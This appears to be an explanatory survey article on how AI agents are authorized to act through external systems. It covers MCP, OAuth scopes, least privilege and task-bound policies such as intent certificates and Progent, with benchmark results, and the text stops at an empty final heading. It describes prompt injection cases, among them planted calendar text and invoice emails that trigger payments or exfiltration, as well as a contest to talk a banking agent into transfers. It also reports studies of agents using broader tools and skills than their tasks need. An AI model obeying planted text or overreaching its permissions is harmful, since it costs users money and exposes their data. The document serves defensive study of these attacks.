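# Trust and authorization between AI agents and external systems

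## What does trust between an AI agent and an external system consist of?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited supervision. The tools can let it read a mailbox, query a database, book a ticket or move money. Most of them connect the agent to an external system, meaning a service, website or other agent that it does not control. The external system has to decide whether to carry out the agent's requests, and the agent has to decide how far to rely on the system and the data it returns. Engineers have long experience with the first decision for ordinary programs, but standards bodies still treat it as an open question for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks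 industry how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how it might convey the intent behind that action.

We will use one example throughout. A user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email. The agent can read the user's mail and make payments from the user's bank account. The bill is for €84. The user expects one payment of at most €100 to the usual supplier, but has told the agent only to "pay the electricity bill". Before the agent opens the email, a fraudster changes the account number in it but leaves the correct supplier's name, amount and due date.

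### The parties, and the path of one payment

The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, here the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers through which authority passes: the human user, the operator who configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints that execute the final operation. Authority begins with the user, and every action should trace back to something the user delegated. The operator can still forbid what the user asks for. The scheme has no layer for the model provider, the company that runs the language model, but the provider also matters because the text of the user's mail passes through its machines whenever an agent uses a hosted model.

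Agents and tools need a common format to communicate. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. The user sees a host application, which runs MCP clients. Each client connects to an MCP server that offers tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

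Suppose that the user's mail and bank account are both reachable through MCP servers. The payment then goes roughly like this:

1. The client asks each server what tools it has. The servers return names, plain-language descriptions and the arguments that each tool takes, and the host puts these in front of the model together with the user's request.
2. The model picks a mail-search tool and writes out a tool call, which is a request to run one function with particular arguments. The client sends it, the mail server returns the bill, and the host adds the bill's text to what the model has already read.
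3. The model writes a second call, this time to a payment tool, with the payee, the account number and €84 as arguments. No money has moved. The call is only a proposal.
4. The host can test the proposal against rules of its own or show it to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the application.
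5. The client sends the call to the payment server along with a credential. The server checks the credential, which is the identity check, then decides whether the rights attached to it cover this operation, and either proceeds or refuses.
6. The payment server makes its own request to the bank, with its own credential. The bank checks identity a second time, applies its own rules and moves the money.
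7. The result travels back to the model, which reads it and may go on to propose something else.

In security engineering, a policy decision point is the component that returns allow, deny or ask, and an enforcement point is the component that carries out that decision. The host, the payment server and the bank can each contain both, but the model contains neither, so it authorizes nothing when it selects the payment tool. As Surapani and colleagues write, "the model proposes", and the surrounding system must still authenticate, decide and enforce.

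Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check, from a guard beside the model to the service's own access control, and find the same trade-off across them. A guard close to the model has access to the task but misses calls that take another route. The bank's own check is much harder to get around, but often it can identify only who holds the credential. In the electricity case, the host has the user's request to pay a bill, while the bank has only a request from a customer's software, properly logged in, to send €84 to an account that exists.

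### Access tokens and OAuth

The credential in step 5 is normally an access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that someone has granted it certain rights. OAuth, the standard for delegated access, defines how the program gets this token without receiving the user's password.

MCP builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns the roles. The MCP client requests access, the MCP server protects the resource, and a separate authorization server interacts with the user and issues tokens. The client has no token on first contact, so the MCP server rejects the request with the standard HTTP code 401 and points to metadata that identifies the authorization server to use. The client opens that server's page in a browser. After the user approves, the authorization server returns a short code. The client exchanges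 this code for a token, which it must attach to every request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for that server, so a token for the mail server doesn't work at the payment server.

A token carries scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read" that specify what its holder may do. If the token is valid but its scopes do not cover the request, the server should return a 403 error and list the scopes it needs. The client can then ask the authorization server for a token with broader scopes. A scope that permits payments does not specify what they are for, such as electricity.

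Authorization is still optional in MCP, and the protocol's initial design did not include authentication, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. South adds that MCP had not fully standardised the connection between the MCP server and the platform behind it, where developers often rely on custom code. In the electricity bill example, this is the connection between the payment server and the bank.

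### Authentication, authorization and trust

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request. According to South, an agent requires two checks: the service must verify that the agent's software is the client it claims to be, and it must also authenticate the human user and capture which permissions that user wants to delegate. Authorization means deciding whether to allow a given request or, in South's terms, whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Authentication establishes only who is involved, so an agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for its request.

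Trust is one party's expectation, based on evidence, that another will behave as required in a given matter. It differs from authorization, so a bank can authorize a small payment by an agent it has little reason to trust, and can refuse an agent it trusts completely because the user never granted it the right to make the payment.

For a long time, the distinction made little practical difference. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, observe that older systems often treated authorization as a stand-in for trust, and that people expected a program to behave predictably once it had logged in and received its rights. That expectation is reasonable for a payroll program. For agents, Shi and colleagues define trust as dynamic confidence in the agent's runtime state and in the provenance of its data, meaning where the data came from. This confidence can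 drop halfway through a task while the permissions stay the same. After the agent reads the altered email, its token is still valid, but the next payment it proposes will use an account number that a stranger supplied.

That definition concerns confidence in the agent. The agent's reliance on the systems it uses needs an account of its own.

### What each side needs to know about the other

The bank wants to know which agent is calling, for whom it acts, and whether this particular payment is justified. Tokens and logins partly answer the first two questions, though South warns that agents at present often act indistinguishably from their users. The third is harder, partly because "justified" can mean two things. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules (it stays under budget, touches only permitted files, calls only authorized tools)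 from whether it is what the user meant. For example, a payment of €84 to the fraudster satisfies a €100 limit but is not at all what the user meant. Compliance with the rules can be given a clear pass or fail, while a match with the user's intent can only be estimated, and the paper objects to the habit of calling both "verified".

The agent also has to establish whether the system is genuine, whether the agent can rely on the data the system returns, and what it may disclose to the system.

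Protocols help most with genuineness. One MCP client may deal with many servers that use different authorization servers, and an attacker can try to pass off one authorization server's response as another's. The July 2026 revision of MCP therefore requires clients to check the issuer whenever an authorization response names one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes this and the revision's other changes as familiar OAuth practice that makes existing trust relationships explicit without introducing a new concept of authorization.

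Reliability is a separate issue, and it affects even tool descriptions. An MCP server can attach hints to a tool, such as a label marking it as read-only. But a server can put that label on a tool that deletes the user's files, so the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were still a proposal, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). As a compromise, the project lets each client decide how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server.

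An AI agent can disclose information through ordinary tool calls, because the server receives whatever the model writes into the arguments. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that applications show users the inputs to a call before sending it.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes authorization trust, which concerns whether an action is legitimate, from information trust, which concerns whether the information behind it is reliable. An agent may have accurate information but no authority to act on it. In the electricity bill example, the agent has the authority to pay, but the information is false. The mail server is genuine and delivers the message it holds, so checking the server's identity would reveal nothing about the account number in the message.

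An agent needs permission to open a mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can use it to put text in front of the model. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it may flow. They want the decision about a tool call to draw on both, so that it considers what authority is available and whether the content that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

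### When data work as instructions

An ordinary mail program treats an email as something to store and display. The developer decided in advance what the program does, and the user starts it by pressing a button, which South describes as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent works out its next step while it runs. It has to infer what the user wants, and how much authority came with the request, from loose language and perhaps from a scanned invoice or a forwarded thread. The same permission can therefore lead to very different actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it has read.

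Some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that data which the model treats as an instruction. This works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the body of an email all reach the model as language. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project acknowledges on its blog that models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or calendar event. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious event description in Google Calendar. The agent read the calendar through an MCP server and also had a tool for running code on the user's machine, so it could carry out the planted instructions.

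Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by their source makes them propose unauthorized actions less often. They object that the result is a probability, and that nobody can verify it against every input an attacker might try. They assume that models are unreliable but do not assume they are malicious, and would treat a model's output as one factor in the authorization decision.

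The altered electricity bill is not strictly a prompt injection, because nothing in the email tells the agent to do anything beyond what the user asked. The agent reads a false account number and acts on it, as a careful human clerk might. It would be prompt injection if the fraudster had added a line asking the recipient to forward the last three bank statements and the model had obeyed. The simpler fraud may be harder to detect, since the agent never departs from its task.

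### The confused deputy

Both frauds follow a pattern older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and Tymshare had given it the right to write to files in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A University of Texas lecture, *Confused Deputy*, describes how a user with no right to access the billing file gave its name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, and because it could, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

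The access check gave a correct answer, but the compiler held authority from two sources, and its request didn't show which one it was using. The user had given it authority for the user's own directory, and Tymshare had given it authority for the directory that held the billing file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy used the episode to argue for capabilities, where a single reference both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it.

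The problem also occurs around agents in a fairly conventional form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security guidance describes how an attacker can exploit MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. The user has already approved the proxy once, and a cookie in the browser records that consent. The attacker registers a client that sends responses to the attacker's own address, then gets the user to click a link. The other company's authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and lets the authorization code go to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. The guidance requires proxies to obtain consent separately for each client.

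A deputy that uses a language model can become confused just by reading text. Surapani and colleagues describe a case similar to the electricity bill example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The external service can authenticate the caller, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

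In that case the agent at least oversteps, since its user never asked it to pay anyone, whereas the user with the electricity bill did ask for a payment. The fraudster has no right to the money but obtains it by supplying one number, which the agent copies into a call. The agent is authorized to make that call because the token is valid, the user allowed the tool, and the €84 payment is under €100.

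## What do static permissions guarantee, and where do they fall short?

The fraudulent €84 payment passed three checks, on the token, the tool and the amount. All three enforce static permissions, which are rights set before the task begins that nothing in the task can change. The payment would pass these checks whether the account number came from the supplier or from a thief. Software has relied on such rights for decades, in several forms.

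### Lists, roles, scopes and attributes

An access list records who may use a resource and how. The list for the user's bank account might have two entries, one for the user and one for the agent. In a large organisation, an administrator has to edit many lists whenever someone joins or changes job. Role-based access control therefore attaches permissions to a role, such as "accounts clerk", and gives people the role. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents that write software, giving each agent one of five tiers. The lowest can read and search files, the next can also write inside declared folders, and the highest has every tool, including the command line.

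OAuth scopes are labels on an access token that describe the rights a user grants to a program. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the task, or any limit on the content.

Attribute-based access control takes some context into account. Its rules test properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, so a bank could allow an agent's payments only in office hours and only to domestic accounts. The rule stays fixed, but its result depends on the facts of each request. The component that applies the rule needs those facts in a form it can check, and a bank doesn't normally have an attribute that records whether a bill is the one the user meant.

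All of these try to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, who set out the principle in 1975, had individual jobs in mind. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organisations assigned rights by role instead because they could not issue an employee with new rights for every task.

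### What a check outside the model guarantees

When a component other than the model enforces a rule, a forbidden call fails even if the model was persuaded to make it. For example, if the user's agent has no right to make payments, the payment server will refuse its request even when a fraudster's email convinces the agent to pay. *Empirical Evaluation* points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however well it reasons, so this protection should hold as models improve.

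How much a static permission guarantees depends largely on where the rule is enforced. *A Deterministic Control Plane* uses a hook, a small program that runs before each shell command and blocks patterns known from past attacks. It also writes prohibitions into the agent's prompt, for example against changing certain version-control settings. The paper calls these prohibitions "hard constraints", but they work only if the model follows them, while the hook doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Declared permissions may also go unenforced. The paper reports that several of the seven coding tools its system supports do little or nothing to block undeclared tools while an agent is running.

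Static permissions that allow everything by default protect only against the dangers that somebody thought to list. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, removes a fully denied tool from the list that the model sees. But OpenCode allows everything inside the project folder by default, and asks the user only in a few cases, such as access to outside folders or to files that typically hold passwords.

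### Rules on the arguments of each call

Many permissions stop at the name of the tool. The strongest static form also inspects the arguments, such as the amount and the recipient. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a specification for this called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of an agent's capabilities and limits. A hook in the software that runs the agent intercepts every tool call and puts it through a fixed procedure:

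1. Deny the call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the capability.
2. Find the policy for that capability. Deny the call if there is none, or if the passport rests on too weak an identity check.
3. Compare the arguments with the passport's limits, for instance the largest permitted payment, and deny the call at the first breach.
4. Otherwise allow the call. Whatever the outcome, sign a record of it.

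The specification also allows the check to ask a person for a decision, but the software doesn't yet implement this. The procedure doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same passport always gets the same result. The rules can only compare numbers and look up entries in lists, which keeps them fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding network time. In one of his illustrations, an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500. The passport check blocks the charge, but a sandbox, which isolates a program from files and networks it shouldn't reach, would allow it because the payment service is a permitted destination.

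For the electricity bill, someone has to choose the limits before the email arrives.

| Rule fixed in advance | The fraudulent €84 payment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General right to pay | Goes through | Any payee and any amount |
| At most €100 per payment | Goes through | Any payee, and repeated payments |
| At most €100 per payment, one payment a month | Goes through | Any payee, with a loss of up to €100 a month |
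| Listed account numbers only | Fails | Nothing outside the list, including a real supplier's new account |

The cap is still useful because the fraudster could have changed the amount to €8,400. Only the list of account numbers stops the fraud, and it works because someone got the right number from a source other than the email. A list of names would not help because the fraudster didn't change the supplier's name. The account list also blocks legitimate payments when the supplier changes banks, or when the user moves house and gets a first bill from a new company.

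### The experiment in *Before the Tool Call*

Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest where participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, across five tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 and 5 used the same model, interface and policy engine but different policies. The tier 1 policy allowed any merchant and high amounts, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At tier 5, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. In several sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the policy engine blocked the transfer when the model requested it.

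Uchibeke argues that agents lack a standard check on each action, and he calls this "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", where alignment means training a model to behave as intended. The results support a narrower claim. The tier 5 policy had no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the first step of the procedure denies every transfer, even a payment to the real electricity company. (Elsewhere the paper describes tier 5 as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set amounts, which is hard to reconcile with this.) A success rate of zero shows that nobody found a way around the engine, though by Uchibeke's account the participants favored persuasion over technical attacks. It doesn't show how many frauds get through a policy that still permits useful payments. Results from the three middle tiers might show that, but the comparison leaves them out.

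The design also has weaknesses. Participants chose their own tier rather than being randomly assigned one, and the study covered only banking. Uchibeke discloses that he founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest.

The tier 1 figures are also evidence against the claim that alignment is irrelevant. Of the 200 attempts that failed there, the policy engine blocked only five. In the other 195, the model never issued a transfer request. When the rules permit an action, the model's own behaviour is the remaining safeguard. Uchibeke accepts this later in the paper, where he lists alignment as one of four layers that a safe system needs.

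An agent paying an electricity bill may be both authorized and aligned, but still be deceived about a fact by a fraudster. A limit on the payment amount can't correct the agent's false belief.

### One permission, good and bad purposes

The permission that lets the agent pay the supplier also lets it pay a fraudster. Some of the best evidence on how common this problem is comes from skills, which are packages of instructions and optional scripts that people download to extend an agent. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories, collects details of the user's computer and sends its report to an external address. Collecting those details and sending the report are legitimate if the user asked for a report that includes them to be sent to that address, but both actions exceed the task if the user asked only for a local summary of risky changes.

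Wu and colleagues therefore define excess privilege relative to a request. An action, such as reading sensitive data or running a command, is over-privileged if the request did not authorize it or the task could be completed without it. To test the second condition, they rerun the skill without the action and compare the results.

The same study also tested the static remedy of permanently deleting the offending actions. Only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (57.83%) could then be completed, because many of the deleted actions were needed for other requests. When the actions were instead made available only to tasks that called for them, all 249 tasks succeeded. But this approach lacked the certainty of a fixed prohibition, and 54 of the 472 cases in which a skill had overstepped remained, partly because agents overlooked the added conditions in long instructions.

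### Harmless permissions, harmful sequences

Permissions that are each reasonable can together allow something nobody would have approved. Surapani and colleagues give the basic case of an agent that may both read private data and send messages, so an attacker could make it read the data and send it out. Suppose the user's agent can also send email so that it can query a bill with the supplier. A planted instruction could make it search the mailbox for bank statements and email them to a stranger, and each call would pass its own permission check.

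Repeated calls cause the same problem. Ten payments of €84 each satisfy a €100 cap but together cost the user €840. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness and compares it to "structuring", the practice of splitting a large transfer into small ones to stay below a reporting threshold. His sample passport contains a daily cap and a limit on calls per minute, but the first version of the specification evaluates each call independently, and he leaves running totals to the next version. A running total depends on what the agent has already done, so it goes beyond a purely static permission.

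### Needs that nobody can predict

A payroll program makes the same few requests every month, so an administrator can list them. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent doesn't know in advance which tool, file or sub-agent a task will require, so whoever sets it up tends to grant broad rights that stay in force between tasks. The agent could ask the user for each new right, but people who see too many requests stop reading them.

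Even someone who knows exactly what a task needs may be unable to grant only that. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Google's and Microsoft's published tables of what each permission allows. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes one method (an operation that a program can request). Of the smallest permissions that include it, one covers 73 methods and the other 148. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports similarly coarse permissions in IronClaw, software for running agents, which has only four to govern what its isolated tools can do.

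The Analytics case has a further complication. The permission with 73 methods is read-only but reaches three services. The one with 148 allows editing but reaches two. Neither contains the other, so "least privilege" has no single answer, and somebody has to decide which risk matters more. Xu found this for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of comparable tasks at Google. He generated the tasks from the companies' own tables, so the rates describe the permission systems and not the daily work of agents. (A separate theoretical argument, which Xu cites, is that no general method can compute the least set of rights.)

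The vendor's risk ratings don't always help in choosing between permissions. For one administrative task on Microsoft Graph, an application can hold a permission that covers 355 operations or one that covers 11. Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level.

Broad grants matter more because agents often use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools for tasks that a less powerful tool could handle. Six of them picked a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did so 64.9% of the time. After a failed attempt, many moved quickly to broader tools. *FORTIS* (2026), another test of this tendency, traces it partly to models preferring tools that require fewer arguments and treating a request about several items as a reason to use a tool that acts on everything at once.

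Most unnecessary tool use may be fairly mild. In *OverAct* (2026), agents mainly made extra look-ups closely related to the request, and different models tended to choose the same unnecessary tools. An agent paying the electricity bill might read a year of bank statements to see what the user usually pays. Whether that matters depends on whose statements they are and where the text goes.

Models choose permissions much better when someone lists the options for them. Xu gave six leading models lists of permissions that would each suffice for a task and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. The models avoided needlessly large grants in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Working agents don't usually start with a list of every sufficient grant.

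### How over-permissioned are deployed agents?

No study measures how often agents in general take excessive actions. In the largest count, Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or just under 10%. They checked a sample of the positive results by hand and judged about 94% correct. But they counted a skill if it overstepped on even one generated task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often users run into the problem.

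*Scanning the Harness* (2026) gives a lower figure for configuration files. Of 2,660 coding-agent setups, 67 (2.5%) declared a broad right to execute commands, and 101 (3.8%) pre-approved a broad set of tools for a skill. The paper's initial count was higher, but it dropped some findings after the documentation showed that one suspicious pattern didn't approve dangerous commands. Its sample was not random, and declared permissions don't show what other credentials the agent can reach.

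Evidence from neighbouring kinds of software is much worse:

- *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, small programs that run on a cloud provider's machines. They held 683 permissions on average and needed 2.4. A few huge grants inflate that average, but the median application still held nine and needed one.
- *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications that connect to Google accounts. Most asked for unrestricted reading and writing of a resource and needed a small part of the data, judging by their descriptions, since the source code wasn't available.
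- Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, could obtain both a description and a permission list for only 1,069 of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 applications. They flagged 139 as unusual for their type. An unusual list isn't necessarily excessive, but in six of the eight they inspected by hand the permissions did look excessive or hard to justify. One, a holiday planner, could edit the calendar of every employee in an organisation.

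Agents often reach data through these same permission systems, so they are probably given broad permissions too. This is an inference, though, and direct examination has so far found broad grants in a minority of agent setups and skills.

### Shared credentials, old keys and narrower tokens

NIST, the US standards agency, treats much of this as a familiar problem in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments and discussions with companies. The post describes practices but doesn't count how often they occur. People commonly give agents their own passwords, which leaves no way to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents API keys, fixed strings that let a program use a service, because that is the quickest way to get something working. A key typically gives access to the whole service and works for anyone who finds it, and people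 leave keys in configuration files and logs. Switching to OAuth doesn't automatically help, because organisations carry over their broad roles.

NIST replies that the essential remedies already exist. Systems can issue tightly limited tokens on demand and restrict each one to a single service. They can also require a program to prove that it holds a secret key when it presents a token, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a working example from GitHub, where an application can receive a token that expires after one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions.

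This works well against theft and against rights that outlive their purpose. If the user's agent held a payment token that expired after ten minutes instead of a permanent key, a thief who found the token in a log a week later couldn't use it. But NIST warns in the post that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or come across a forgotten credential with wider rights.

A short-lived token doesn't make the electricity payment safe either, because the fraud takes only seconds. The token would have to name the payee, which an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows. The bank could then issue a token that permits one payment of €84 to one account. But the token request has to include the account number, and if the agent copies it from the email, the bank will authorize a payment to the fraudster despite the token's narrow scope.

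## How can a request be judged by the task the user set?

A system can set a payment's limits from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written, so that a fraudster's account number can't enter those limits. These limits form a task policy, which is a temporary set of permissions for one request. Static permissions only determine whether the agent may make payments at all, so the task policy is needed to determine whether a particular payment fits a request such as "pay the electricity bill."

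### From the request to a temporary policy

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, break the process into explicit steps. They put a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through, between the agent and the application. The gateway already enforces static permissions. To these they add an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user's request permits. For the electricity bill it would work roughly like this:

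1. The gateway reads the user's authenticated message before the agent opens any mail. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the model's own earlier replies and its long-term memory can help the agent plan, but the gateway never derives permissions from them.
2. A set of rules or a language model extracts the permitted kinds of action from the message (reading, creating, deleting, exporting and so on), the records they may touch, and limits such as a maximum amount. The certificate stores these with a confidence score and an expiry time.
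3. The gateway combines the certificate with the static permissions. A call must satisfy both.
4. The gateway removes tools that the task doesn't need from the list the model sees. The agent keeps mail search and payment, and loses the tools for forwarding and deleting mail.
5. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares its arguments and expected effect with the certificate. It may carry out the call, refuse it, ask the user what they meant, or hold it for review.
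6. The certificate expires after a fixed time, after a number of turns in the conversation, or once the action is complete.

The prototype so far implements only the time limit in step 6. In the paper's sample certificate, that limit is five minutes, which is long enough to pay the same bill twice unless another check prevents it.

"Intent" here means the certificate's bounded reading of what the user wrote. It doesn't cover what the user privately wanted or the agent's own aims.

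Steps 4 and 5 are both necessary, because a payment tool that stays visible can be used to pay €900 as well as €84. Zhu and Wang gave three models 54 attack tasks each. Hiding unneeded tools reduced the share of tasks in which the model proposed something unsafe from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 89% to 59% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 93% to 70% for Qwen3-Next-80B. When they added the check on each call, no unsafe proposal got through.

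### The intersection rule

Step 3 is the simplest part of the design and the easiest to defend:

effective rights = static rights ∩ task rights

The symbol ∩ means what both sets contain. Suppose the static permissions let the agent read mail and pay anyone up to €1,000, while a correct task policy permits one payment of at most €100. A €900 transfer satisfies the static permissions but not the task policy, so the gateway refuses it.

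If the model that writes the task policy mistakenly permits payments of any size and the deletion of mail, the agent still can't delete mail or pay €1,100, because its static permissions include neither. At worst, a faulty task policy leaves the agent with all of its static permissions, just as if there were no task policy.

Zhu and Wang prove this almost by definition, because the gateway accepts a call only if the static check succeeds, whatever the certificate contains. The proof assumes that the static permissions are correct and that no call bypasses the gateway.

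The proof doesn't show that the agent stays within the user's request. Under the faulty policy above, the €900 transfer goes through. To rule that out, Zhu and Wang need two further conditions that don't follow from the intersection rule. The certificate must be no broader than the request, and the gateway must not underestimate what a call will do.

A task policy can also be too narrow, which keeps the money safe but blocks the payment the user wanted. The policy protects the user only at the gateway, because the bank sees just a valid credential unless it accepts something like a signed payment mandate that states the user's terms.

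### Who writes the policy, and when

A policy written later in a task can use more information, but more of that information may come from an attacker. Four recent designs differ in when the policy is written.

The conditions for judging a request can be written as early as an application's development, before any user has asked for anything. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to study each function of an application while developers are still building it. The model predicts the intents a user might have for calling the function and writes conditions for each. For example, an agent doing a clean-up may delete only old files in temporary folders, but it may delete a particular file if the user named it. When a user's request arrives, a second model picks the matching intent from the prepared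 list and extracts details such as a recipient. It does this while the agent starts planning, which hides some of the delay.

Gong and colleagues prepare policies in advance partly because a model's policies vary from one attempt to the next. When they had a model repeatedly generate policies for the same functions, with the randomness of its output set to zero, the average similarity was only 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical, and 0.60 for meaning alone. A prepared policy is the same for every user, so developers can review and correct it once. But someone must predict the user's purpose in advance. If no prepared intent fits, the system falls back on a default, and it may have to ask the user or make the agent plan again.

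*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task when the user makes the request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date, file names and the addresses of known correspondents, but never the body of an email. An ordinary program then enforces the policy, so planted text can't influence the enforcement. Intent certificates are also created at the time of the request, but they fit it into a fixed set of action types, while Conseca's model writes its own conditions.

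If the developer includes a list of colleagues' addresses in the trusted context, the model can restrict outgoing mail to the right team. But Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain malicious instructions, so even this list is safe only if outsiders can't add to it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. It is a small language for rules about tool calls. A rule might allow the payment tool to send at most €100 to a given account number. The program checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule mentions. People can write fixed rules for all tasks, and a model writes the rules for each task from the user's request.

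As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new version of the task rules. Progent first asks the model whether the latest tool call could justify a change, without showing it the call's result. The model sees the result and writes the new rules only if it answers yes. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be true together, then compares the old and new versions. The new rules take effect at once unless they allow a call that the old ones blocked. In that case they need approval, and either a person decides or a setting accepts or rejects all such requests. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

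Progent applies the intersection rule less strictly than the certificates do. The task rules can't override a fixed rule that expressly forbids or allows a call. When no fixed rule covers a call, the task rules alone determine whether it is allowed. The paper claims that the combined policy never permits more than the fixed rules, but its procedure guarantees this only for calls that the fixed rules expressly forbid. An operator who wants a firm limit therefore has to prohibit calls explicitly or rely on the limits of the credential itself.

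| Design | Who writes the task policy | When | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Space | A model, with developers reviewing | Before release; another model selects the matching part for each request | The operating system, the applications, and the choice of intent |
| Conseca | A model | At the start of each task | The developer's selection of safe context, and the model's grasp of the task |
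| Intent certificates | Rules or a model at the gateway | At each request, or each step of a longer task | The static permissions, the separation of the user's message from other text, and each tool's declared effects |
| Progent | A model, alongside fixed rules written by people | At the start, with changes as the agent learns more | The first policy, and whoever approves additions |

All four also take the user's own request to be honest. (Zhu and Wang do consider a malicious user, but rely on the static permissions to contain one.)

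### The AgentDojo benchmark

Two of the four papers test their design on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent does everyday jobs with working tools. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The tasks involve banking, travel, Slack messaging, and a workspace of mail, calendar and files. A user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the data contains a planted instruction to send the attacker a security code. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports 629 security test cases in the benchmark. The usual scores are the share of user tasks completed, with and without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

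The next table gives each paper's main results. The rows are not a ranking, because the papers used different models and, for Conseca and the certificates, different tasks. Arrows show the change from the agent's result without the defence to its result with it.

| Design and models | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Space (DeepSeek-V3) | 53.75% → 35.48%, under attack | 47.18% → 1.97% | 48% more time, 34% more tokens |
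| Conseca (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 | No rate given; one planted instruction tested | Seconds to write each policy |
| Intent certificates (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-Next-80B) | 0 of 108 without review; 36 reached a draft | 0 of 198 carried out; 40 accepted as drafts | 95% of trials finished within 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model |
| Progent (GPT-4o) | Little changed, according to the paper | 39.9% → 1.0% | 1.94-fold slowdown and 1.61 times additional tokens, as cited in the Context Space paper |

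Every model in the table is well behind those in use in late 2026. Newer models may follow planted text less often, even without a defence. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### What the results measure

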